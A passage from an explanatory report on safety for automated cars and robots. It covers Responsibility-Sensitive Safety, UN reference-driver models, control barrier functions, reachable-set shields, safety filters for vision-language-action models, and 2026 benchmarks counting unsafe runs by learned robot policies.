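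Excessive caution can also reduce safety, because it can confuse or provoke other drivers. One respondent to a British government inquiry warned that people might drive more aggressively around automated cars that drove too cautiously. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, since these values determine what road users may expect of one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restated RSS as a system of obligations and permissions, similarly treated the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. A gap that suits one city may therefore be wrong for another, even if the cars are the same.

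IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), covers part of this choice. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a given set of scenarios. For a car following another, for example, developers would have to consider how hard the car in front might brake. The standard's working group says that a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, offers guidance on finding suitable values for these assumptions. Developers can therefore comply with IEEE 2846 and still choose different following distances.

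IEEE 2846 also excludes errors of perception and prediction, and its working group states that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. This is a serious omission for a learned controller, because a car that fails to detect a cyclist calculates no distance to the cyclist and can hit them while its software classifies every distance as safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. If each subsystem failed in one hour out of 32,000, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. The researchers estimated that developers could check this with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But the calculation holds only if the subsystems fail independently, which may not be true of trained networks.

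### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on highways. Its original text, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, sets a minimum following distance of 20.8 metres at 50 km/h and 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. At 54 km/h, the speed in the RSS example, the minimum is about 23 metres, slightly less than RSS requires with the values used above.

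For situations that its specific rules don't cover, the regulation requires the system to limit risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex describes two computer models of such a driver, called reference drivers. Engineers simulate a traffic situation with one of these models driving to see whether it crashes. If it doesn't, a crash in that situation counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too.

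In one model, the driver ignores a car cutting in from the next lane until that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if the cars would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², and the driver never steers.

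Suppose the automated car is closing on the other car at 10 m/s when the other car leaves the centre of its lane. With these values, the model's car gets 11.5 metres closer before it starts to brake and about 9.5 metres closer while it brakes, so it avoids a crash if the gap is more than about 21 metres. If the gap is smaller, the crash counts as unpreventable, and the regulation is more lenient if the automated system crashes. A longer reaction time in the model would therefore reduce the number of crashes a manufacturer must prevent.

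The other reference driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes early and in proportion to the risk. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when a situation is becoming risky and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash looks imminent.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real cut-ins in which a driver had narrowly avoided a crash by braking. The events came from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. The researchers reconstructed the paths of both cars from video and radar, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

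The model with fixed reaction times generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The Fuzzy Safety Model generally braked much earlier than the drivers, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the first model isn't competent and careful and that the Fuzzy Safety Model seems overly careful.

The evidence against the late-braking model is stronger than the evidence against the Fuzzy Safety Model. Under the late-braking model, an automated car would be excused for crashes that ordinary volunteers avoided, and three such cases are enough to show that the problem exists. For the Fuzzy Safety Model, the study's software flagged near-crashes by signs such as hard braking, so it may have missed drivers who eased off early. The model brakes earlier than people who nearly crashed, but that could just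 be careful driving. To tell whether it is too cautious, researchers would need to know how often it also brakes when nothing is wrong.

The sample was also small. It left out drivers who were distracted or who steered to avoid a collision, and it covered only one kind of conflict.

### What "competent and careful" means in 2026

The same standard now applies well beyond lane-keeping. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems in general. UN News (2026) reported that it requires them to match or exceed a competent human driver. The regulation becomes binding at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, according to a United Nations notice (2026). Countries can write a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, into their own law. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts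 Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the central principle of its January draft was that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

Regulation 185 treats the careful human driver as a general concept and doesn't prescribe a model with fixed reaction times. The text drafted in 2026 for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers compare the system with a reference driver, check that it shows the behaviours expected of a good driver, or combine the two. It doesn't favour any of these approaches. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain their choice, account for national differences and take care in selecting any data on human drivers.

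Britain's Department for Transport prefers to define safety by how a vehicle behaves. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), its consultation on the country's safety principles, proposes ten principles, such as anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one and the collision figures would arrive only after the government had authorised the vehicles. The consultation also describes a Dutch proposal for lane-keeping systems, which would define the standard of a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

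All these versions set a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) instead defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A fleet could pass this test by avoiding the crashes that drunk drivers cause, even if it handled some junctions worse than a sober driver would.

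### Hand signals and other hard cases

A car can keep every distance that RSS requires and still drive past a police officer who is holding up a hand to stop it at a green light. The rules cover collisions, and the officer may be stopping the car for another reason, such as a flooded road ahead.

Defenders of RSS can reply that it is only meant to limit what the rest of the driving software may do, and that another part should handle obeying police officers. RSS can also take some account of signals, because it lets priority change from moment to moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian crossing where priority depends on the traffic light, and an officer's raised hand could be treated the same way. But the car would first have to recognise the gesture, probably with a trained network, and the RSS proof doesn't cover that step. A standard based on behaviour deals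 with the case more directly. The British draft requires vehicles to detect and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services and other authorised officials.

A different weakness of the reference driver is that someone has to model it before anyone can compare a car with it. The two models in Regulation 157 cover three kinds of highway conflict, and modelling a careful driver's response to a police officer or a child near an ice-cream van would be much harder. Olleja and colleagues want developers to test such models against more near-crashes, of every type the models are meant to cover, and on several measures of safety. They don't argue for abandoning the models.

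Examiners can judge behaviour without a model of this kind, but a driving test is short. A short test works for people because someone who handles twenty junctions well will probably cope with the next one. That inference is much less reliable for a learned controller, given the gaps in its training data. The Department for Transport expects that a fleet of vehicles that show the right behaviours will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. British law provides a check on this prediction by requiring the government to assess the fleet's performance every year.

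The car's design also affects which approach is practical. RSS needs the position and speed of every nearby road user, so the manufacturer of an end-to-end system might have to add separate software to detect them. A comparison with a reference driver needs only the outcome of each situation, so it works the same way however the car reached its decision. But it covers only the situations that someone has thought to simulate, while a distance rule can run in the car all the time. The draft UN guidance would allow a manufacturer to combine the two, using a reference driver to judge the car's performance beforehand and a distance rule to limit the car on the road.

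## Mathematical proofs and run-time filters that override unsafe actions

The proof behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety holds for any driving software that obeys its rules, however that software works. Robot engineers use the same approach. They can prove, under stated assumptions, that a robot arm will stay away from people if every command passes through a safety filter, though nobody can yet prove this for a vision-language-action model (VLA) without one. The proof covers the filter, the machine's mechanics and the surroundings, and it allows for the learned controller sending any command at all.

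To build such a proof, engineers choose a set of safe states and show that, from every state in it, at least one available command keeps the machine in the set. The filter lets only such commands through, so a machine that starts in the set stays there whatever the controller proposes, even if its output is random.

### Why engineers rarely verify the network itself

Researchers can also try to prove a property of the network directly, for example that the commanded speed stays below 0.25 m/s for every input in some range. Many networks consist of units that output their input when it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Once a verification program fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verification programs can rule out large groups of patterns at once, but the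 general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Such proofs are likely to be especially hard for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which have billions of weights.

A method that needs less computation calculates a range of possible outputs for each unit and passes the ranges from layer to layer. It never misses an unsafe output, but it can raise false alarms. Suppose two units always output the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but calculating from the two separate ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. In a deep network, these overestimates can build up until the calculated range includes commands that the network would never issue.

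Even a perfect verification program would need a precise statement to check. For a small network whose inputs are a distance and a speed, engineers can write one, such as "brake whenever the distance is below a metre". For a network that takes camera images, they would have to define the set of all images that show a child about to step forward, and nobody knows how to do that. Proofs about image networks therefore tend to be local, showing only that slight changes to the pixels of one particular image won't change the output much. A filter's rule is easier to write because it concerns positions and speeds, although another program still has to measure them.

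### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, turns the safe set into a rule for choosing commands. It is non-negative when the machine's state x is safe and negative when it isn't, so the safe set is h(x) ≥ 0. The filter allows h to fall, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Multiplying both sides by e^(γt) and rearranging shows that h·e^(γt) never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt). If h starts at or above zero, it therefore stays at or above zero.

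The condition becomes a limit on the command because the command affects how fast h changes. For many machines the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes what happens without one and g describes the command's effect. By the chain rule, the condition is then

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −γh

The only unknown is u, and it appears linearly. The filter looks for the command that satisfies this inequality and is closest to the controller's proposal u₀:

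minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to the inequality

Each further obstacle or body part adds another inequality, and a computer can usually solve the whole problem in milliseconds.

A robot driving straight at a wall might be required to stay at least 0.1 metres from it. If the robot could change speed instantly, h could be the distance to the wall minus 0.1, and the condition would limit the speed to γh. With γ = 2 per second, the filter would leave a constant command of 1 m/s unchanged until the robot was 0.6 metres from the wall. It would then reduce the speed in proportion to h, and a second later the robot would be 0.17 metres from the wall and moving at 0.14 m/s.

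Real brakes are limited, so this h isn't valid for every γ. With γ = 10, the filter would first intervene 0.2 metres from the wall. A robot that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs exactly that distance to stop from 1 m/s, so it would use up the whole margin and come to rest against the wall. The remedy is to include the braking distance in h. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the available deceleration, then

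h = d − 0.1 − v²/(2a)

The command u is now an acceleration towards the wall. The distance shrinks at rate v and the braking distance grows at rate vu/a, so the condition becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

The table gives the limit for a robot moving at 1 m/s, with a = 2.5 m/s² and γ = 2.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.7 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| 0.8 m | 0.5 m | 0 |
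| 0.5 m | 0.2 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 0.3 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² |

If the controller commands more speed at 0.5 metres, the filter brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead. At the edge of the safe set, the condition requires full braking, and the proof depends on the robot's ability to deliver it. On a slippery floor that allowed only 1.5 m/s², this assumption would fail, and the robot in the last row would hit the wall at about 0.3 m/s even though the mathematics was correct.

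### A barrier function built from the ISO distance rule

Parma and colleagues applied this method to the separation-distance rule in ISO 10218. They define h as the smallest predicted distance between person and arm during an emergency stop, minus the rule's margin. Their filter predicts the person's path from measured speed and acceleration and updates the prediction 500 times a second, whereas the standard module assumes a constant walking speed.

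They tested two versions on a UR10e, a mid-sized industrial arm, and in the simulation described earlier, which replayed a person's recorded movements. One version lets the arm swerve freely to keep its distance. The other can slow the arm and limits how far it may stray from its planned path. The table gives the simulation results.

| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached | Mean path error |
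|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distance module | 41 | 100% | never leaves its path |
| Filter that swerves freely | 994 | 62.9% | 38.4 mm |
| Filter that slows down and limits swerving | 789 | 92.9% | 14.3 mm |

The version that slows down completed 19 times as many laps as the standard module. Its path error was 63% smaller than the error of the version that swerves freely. The standard module had a smaller path error still, because it can only slow down or stop on its path. On the real arm, the mean errors were 11.3 and 23.2 millimetres. A factory might accept an arm that misses one planned point in fourteen for moving boxes, but probably not for welding.

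The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better prediction, because the new filters could also steer the arm around the person, which the standard module couldn't. The person was a recording, so they couldn't react to a swerving arm.

Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework mathematically guarantees safety, but in their own test on the real arm, h sometimes fell below zero when the person moved quickly towards the robot. At some of those moments the arm was still moving towards the person because it couldn't reverse at once. The prediction assumes constant acceleration during the stop, and people don't move like that. A larger margin would help, but the arm would lose some of the extra laps. In 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, the software failed to find a solution in time and repeated the previous command. Repeating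 a command for two milliseconds is probably harmless, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### Shields based on reachable sets

While a barrier function constrains the command at each instant, a shield checks a whole movement before the robot starts it. Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich developed a shield for robot arms that permits a movement only if the arm can stop safely afterwards. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extended this shield to allow gentle contact.

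In each control cycle, the original shield takes the next short piece of the proposed movement and adds a braking movement that brings the arm to rest. It then calculates everywhere the arm could be during that period, given small errors in following its path, and everywhere each part of the person's body could be. If these two reachable sets don't overlap, the arm carries out the proposed piece. If they do, the arm follows the braking movement from the last check that succeeded.

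The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at the start of some cycle it has a verified braking movement in reserve. If the new movement passes the check, the arm carries out its first piece, and the braking movement attached to it becomes the new reserve. If the new movement fails the check, the arm follows the old reserve. Either way, the arm enters the next cycle with a verified way to stop, so it always has one, whatever the controller proposes.

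An arm moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 2.5 m/s² needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. If no part of a person's body moves faster than 1.6 m/s, a hand could move up to 0.64 metres in that time. The shield therefore lets the arm continue towards the hand only if the gap exceeds 0.84 metres, plus allowances for measurement errors and delays. This is close to the ISO distance rule, but the shield applies it in three dimensions to every arm segment and body part. According to Thumm and colleagues, such shields can let an arm keep working when a person is only about 20 centimetres away.

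The extended version also permits movements that could end in contact if the arm's kinetic energy would be low enough. The energy limit depends on whether the arm could trap the person. The shield rules out trapping if the body part can't reach a table or wall, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from the surface. For a sharp-edged tool and a hand, the limits are 0.02 joules with trapping and 0.375 joules without. In one test the arm had an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms, so these limits correspond to speeds of 0.10 and 0.42 m/s.

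The researchers recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws, then simulated an arm working beside them. With the extended shield, the arm covered 92.6% of the distance it would have covered without a safety system. It covered 59.2% with a shield that prevented all contact and 6.8% with a fixed stop zone. Tests with people beside the real arm gave similar results, 93.7% with the extended shield and 55.9% with the shield that prevented all contact.

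To check the forces, the team made the arm clamp a measuring instrument 100 times, with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. No reading exceeded its limit. The researchers entered the position of the body part by hand, so the tests are good evidence that the shield slows the arm enough when it has the right position, but they don't show whether a tracking system would supply it.

A car can use the same scheme by keeping a verified emergency manoeuvre in reserve, but other road users' reachable sets grow quickly. A car moving at 15 m/s could travel 45 metres in three seconds even without accelerating. The calculation must therefore assume that other drivers obey some traffic rules, much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does. The manoeuvre must also end somewhere safer than a fast lane, such as the hard shoulder.

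### When an assumption fails

Besides the limit on human speed, Thumm and colleagues' guarantee for the shield depends on the tracking system's errors and delays staying within known bounds, the arm following its path closely, and nobody deliberately moving into a painful contact. The trapping check also needs a map of every surface that could trap a person, and someone has to tell the system if an unusually large person is working nearby.

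Some failures still leave partial protection. In the example above, suppose the person lunges at 3 m/s from the minimum distance of 0.84 metres just as the arm starts to brake. The hand reaches the arm after 0.23 seconds, when the arm is still moving at about 0.43 m/s. By the rough contact limits worked out earlier, that speed is low enough for a free hand but more than twice the limit for a breastbone.

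This protection doesn't cover a person the robot hasn't detected, just as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety doesn't protect a cyclist the car has missed. It also doesn't cover people near a part that the robot's body model gets wrong, for example when the arm carries a long pipe that the model leaves out.

The fallback can fail too. A walking humanoid must take further steps to stop without falling, and the filter would have to verify those steps as well. If an outside push leaves no safe sequence of steps, the set of permitted commands is empty, and no filter can find a safe one. Engineers can make this less likely by widening the margins.

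### Filters for vision-language-action models

Factory shields usually rely on a known workspace and a dedicated tracking system. A robot run by a VLA may face a cluttered, unmapped table, where it has to touch some objects while avoiding others. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier-function filter to existing VLAs without retraining them. A separate vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. Other software locates that object in depth images and fits an ellipsoid around it. The filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second one around the gripper.

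Their theorem guarantees that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if the vision-language model names the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. The software may break the second assumption, because it removes stray readings by discarding the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre. If the object is a pan, some of those points may belong to the handle, and the gripper could then hit the handle without violating the filter's condition. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the arm.

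Hu and colleagues also created SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 1,600 runs in which household objects stand near the target or in the arm's path. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) used it to test a filter that protects the whole arm. Their software divides the space around the robot into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero at obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. The filter uses this function as h and applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and on any object the arm is holding.

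The table gives their results for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. In an unsafe success, the robot completes its task but breaks a safety limit on the way, here by hitting an obstacle.

| | No filter | Gripper-only filter (Hu and colleagues) | Whole-arm filter without held object | Whole-arm filter with held object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 91.2% |
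| Tasks completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 52.2% | 55.5% |
| Tasks completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 38.0% | 52.1% |
| Unsafe successes | 30.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% | 3.4% |

With held objects included, the whole-arm filter had a third as many collisions as the gripper-only filter. Their rates of safe task completion, 52.1% and 54.4%, differed by less than the statistical error. In 39% of runs with the whole-arm filter, the arm hit nothing but didn't finish the task. Wilkinson and colleagues saw many of these failures when the VLA kept directing the arm toward something the filter wouldn't let it touch, or when the task needed a long detour that the VLA didn't plan.

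Collisions still happened in 8.8% of runs, although the filter comes with a proof. Sometimes the sensors never detected the obstacle, or the held object slipped in the gripper and no longer matched its model. At other times the simulator registered contact with an invisible outline around an object, and the arm then stopped following its commanded speed. Each of these breaks an assumption of the proof, so the 91.2% of runs without a collision measures the whole system's performance in this simulator and is not a proven probability.

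The team also ran the filter on a real Franka arm that had learned to put a banana in a bowl from 430 demonstrations without obstacles. In one trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace, and the arm completed the task twice while h stayed positive. This shows that the computer can run the filter in real time, but one trial is too few to usefully estimate a collision rate. To let the arm touch the banana, the software deletes everything inside a box around it from the map of obstacles. This is a hazard because if a person reached for the same banana, part of their hand could fall inside the box and disappear from the map.

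*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to tell targets from obstacles. Many VLAs contain attention heads, parts of the network that give different weights to different regions of an image. One head in π0.5 reliably gave most weight to the object the arm was about to approach. The filter reads this head at every step and treats all other objects as obstacles. Each reading takes less than a millisecond, so the filter can keep up with a changing scene.

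Park and colleagues added slowly moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 70.8% of runs with a filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start, and in 26.9% with the attention-based filter. With stationary obstacles, the attention-based filter did somewhat worse than the other, with collisions in about 27% of runs against 21%, but the other filter had exact data from the simulator. Park and colleagues describe their h as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

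This makes the filter less independent of the model it checks. If π0.5 mistakes a wine glass for the cup it should pick up, the filter may remove the glass from its list of obstacles, so a single mistake makes both programs fail. The researchers' data suggest that the attention signal is weakest when the VLA is struggling. In 80 runs of longer tasks, a randomly chosen successful run had more early attention on the right object than a randomly chosen failed run 89% of the time. The filter has some protection against this because it treats every object as an obstacle when no target stands out clearly.

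### Limits in words and limits with probabilities

Users may want safety limits other than distances, such as having a robot avoid one particular bottle or not put a heavy box on a fragile one. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that takes instructions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". It estimates the smallest safety margin the robot would have from now on if it took the proposed action and then did its best to stay safe. If the estimate is too low, the filter searches for a similar action with a higher estimate. Engineers can calculate this margin exactly for simple systems and get a proof of safety, but here a neural network estimates it from camera images, so there is no such proof.

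The filter reduced collisions modestly and made the robot worse at its tasks. In a simulated block-moving task, it cut collisions from 76% to 46% of runs, while task success fell from 100% to 40%. When the researchers gave a version of the filter exact object positions, collisions stayed at 46%, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. In a wiping task with camera images, collisions fell only from 84% to 72% of runs, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did distinguish between objects, though. When the robot headed for an object the instruction hadn't mentioned, it made contact in 74% of runs, compared with 26% for an object it had to avoid.

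Training a filter of this kind also requires a way to label violations. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as judges of single scenes. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of the violations. They therefore based their training labels on distances from the simulator. This method would be hard to use for limits such as "don't spill".

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with a probabilistic safety guarantee. The filter uses a simulation of the robot and its surroundings to test about a thousand random arm positions near the current one. It removes regions with collisions until the remaining region passes a statistical test, which is designed to ensure with 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of that region is unsafe. The filter then shortens the proposed movement to stay inside the region. If no region passes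 the test in time, the arm moves towards the middle of the region it has.

This guarantee limits the chance of a collision to about 2% per step only if the controller is equally likely to choose any point in the region, and a controller that heads for an object near an obstacle doesn't choose that way. Even at 2%, a run of 1,000 steps would almost certainly include a collision. The paper may also use too few samples. Its formula requires about 2,120 with the listed settings, assuming a natural logarithm, but those settings give 1,024.

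The measured results were far better than the bound. In simulation, the arm was in collision in 31.3% of time steps without the filter and in 0.02% or 0.04% with it (the paper gives both figures). The filter reduced task success from 73.3% to 66.4%. On a real arm with an obstacle in its path, every unfiltered run had a collision, and none of the 25 filtered runs did. With so few runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. The filter assumes that obstacles barely move, so neither the guarantee nor these tests cover people.

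### Making the controller and the filter work together

Filters often make a robot fail at its task, because each correction can push the arm into a position that the training data don't cover. One remedy is to correct only the arm's speed. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) used reachable sets to check a learned controller's planned path and braked the arm along that path when necessary. In their experiments, which included three real tasks with people, task success was up to 68% better than with filters that push the arm aside. But if an obstacle stays on the path, the arm will wait in front of it.

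Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, changed the training data instead. They placed an obstacle in the way of a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. All controller versions learned from the same number of demonstrations. Some demonstrations followed the usual direct path, some took varied paths without an obstacle, and others went around an obstacle on different sides. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the filtered robot completed the task without a collision. GR00T N1.5 is a VLA from Nvidia.

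| Controller and task | Direct paths only | Varied paths added | Routes around obstacles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The varied paths probably matter most in practice, because the people recording them didn't need to know what obstacles the robot would meet. The paths helped even when the researchers later changed the obstacle's size, type or position. Each percentage comes from 20 runs, so small differences between the last two columns could be chance, but the gap between 5% and 65% is very unlikely to be.

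The robot still needed the filter after training on the new demonstrations. With the filter on, none of the runs in the table had a collision. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on routes around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, those figures fell to 50% and 35%.

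## Laboratory tests of learned robot policies

A safety filter can correct only for hazards it can measure, and each correction may spoil the task, so a learned policy's behavior without a filter also matters. In 2026 several research groups tested policies without a filter, nearly always in simulation, and counted how often the policies broke safety limits.

### Writing limits as formulas

Most robot benchmarks score only whether the robot finished its task. A robot that slams a bottle into a shelf still passes if the bottle ends up in the right place. To find out what such scores miss, *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 policies in 22,500 runs on two existing simulated benchmarks, recording forces, positions and joint torques as well as task success. Eighteen policies did tabletop tasks from LIBERO and nine did kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, with three doing both.

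The researchers wrote each safety limit in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measurements change over time. The limit on contact force is

G[0,T] (F(t) < 200 N)

Here F(t) is the largest contact force at time t, and G[0,T] means "at every moment of the run". The software also calculates a margin, which is the smallest value of 200 − F(t) during the run. If the force peaks at 260 newtons, the margin is −60 and the run counts as unsafe. A severity score puts violations measured in different units on one scale. For force, it rises from 0 at 200 newtons to 1 at 400, so the 260-newton peak scores 0.3.

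Some limits apply only part of the time. The one on tilting is

G[0,T] (carrying(t) ⇒ tilt(t) < 15°)

The arrow means "if, then", so the formula restricts the tilt only while the robot is carrying something. For tasks that require tilting, such as putting a bottle in a wine rack, the software drops the limit.

| What the software checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between arm and furniture, between held object and furniture, or in any other contact | 200 N |
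| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of an object while the robot carries it | 15° |
| Downward slip of an object in the gripper | 2 cm |
| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m |
| Contact between parts of the arm | none allowed |

The scenes contain no people, and the thresholds are proxies for harm. Fan and colleagues based the 200-newton threshold loosely on the ISO force limits for contact with people, but in these tests it mostly applies to furniture and crockery. It would be a poor limit for people, because half the volunteers in the pain experiments described earlier reported pain from a blunt blow to the breastbone at 68 newtons or less.

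### How often successful runs were unsafe

Fifteen of the tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their tasks, but each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchens, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs were unsafe. The table shows a selection.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Runs within all limits | Unsafe share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop: OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% | 16% |
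| Tabletop: GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 25% |
| Tabletop: π0.5 | 96.6% | 77.6% | 22% |
| Tabletop: VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17% |
| Kitchen: GR00T N1.5 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 56% |
| Kitchen: GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 46% |
| Kitchen: Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46% |

A policy's success rate was a weak guide to its safety. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed almost twice as many kitchen tasks as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, but the same share of both policies' successes were unsafe. This isn't surprising, because their training doesn't penalise shoving during a task.

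On the tabletop, most unsafe successes involved a hard contact or a nudged object. In the kitchens, they mostly involved hard contacts and tilted objects. No run exceeded the torque limit. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit, so either the task is very hard to do gently or the limit is too strict for it.

### How far the results depend on the thresholds

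Fan and colleagues rescored the same runs with different thresholds. The table gives the unsafe share of successful runs, averaged over policies.

| Thresholds | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit of 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit of 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Objects may move 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Objects may tilt 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| All limits relaxed (500 N, 50 mm, 30°, 176 N·m) | 2.4% | 19.0% |

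The choice of force limit affects the results most. When all the limits are relaxed, almost no successful tabletop runs break one, but almost a fifth of successful kitchen runs still do. Moderate changes to the limits mostly preserved the ranking of the policies, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing policies than for estimating how dangerous any of them is.

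Many force violations were also very short. In the typical tabletop case, the force exceeded 200 newtons for one 50-millisecond control step, and the simulator only approximates such spikes. When the researchers counted only forces that lasted at least two steps, the fifteen best tabletop policies were still unsafe in 10% to 22% of runs, as were 26% to 46% of successful kitchen runs. Excluding the shorter forces suits furniture better than people, because a blow to the arm or thigh can reach its peak force within about 40 milliseconds.

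The team also ran a small test on real hardware. A low-cost SO-101 arm, controlled by a policy called SmolVLA, tried 40 times to put a packet or can in a box. It succeeded 26 times, and four of those successes were unsafe. With so few trials, the true share of successes that are unsafe could be from about 6% to 34%. One researcher judged the trials from video, checking only for slipping and disturbing other objects because the arm had no calibrated force sensors.

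In all four unsafe successes, the object slipped or fell too early but still landed in the box. The tabletop simulations had essentially no slips beyond the limit. The arms, objects and criteria differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a simulator can miss a whole type of failure.

### Weak policies and hidden hazards

For *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as hot pans, fragile objects and narrow gaps. A policy might seem safe simply because it does little, so they classified both successes and failures as safe or unsafe.

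| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

The weaker policies were more dangerous. ACT, a relatively simple policy trained by imitation, broke a limit in about half its runs, mostly while failing. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, broke one in about a fifth. Fan and colleagues similarly found that 58% of failures broke a limit, compared with 22% of successes. More skill therefore probably makes a clumsy robot safer, but the kitchen results suggest that it stops helping when nothing in the training discourages rough handling.

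Lyu and colleagues also measured how long a robot stayed near a hazard. In one run, the arm lifted a pot but spent 62% of the time too close to a hot area or a boundary. A count of violations would record only one brief boundary crossing. Rearranged scenes and degraded camera images made the policies less safe, while ordinary rewording of instructions had little effect. Deliberately manipulated inputs can also cause unsafe movement.

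Some hazards exist before the robot moves. For example, if a robot has to put a coffee can on a plate and a bottle is leaning on the can, moving the can directly completes the task but makes the bottle fall. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 97 simulated tasks in which the direct route is unsafe but a safe one exists. In 27 tasks the robot must first deal with something in the scene, such as the leaning bottle. In 40 it must avoid a hazard on the way, and in 30 it must leave the objects stable.

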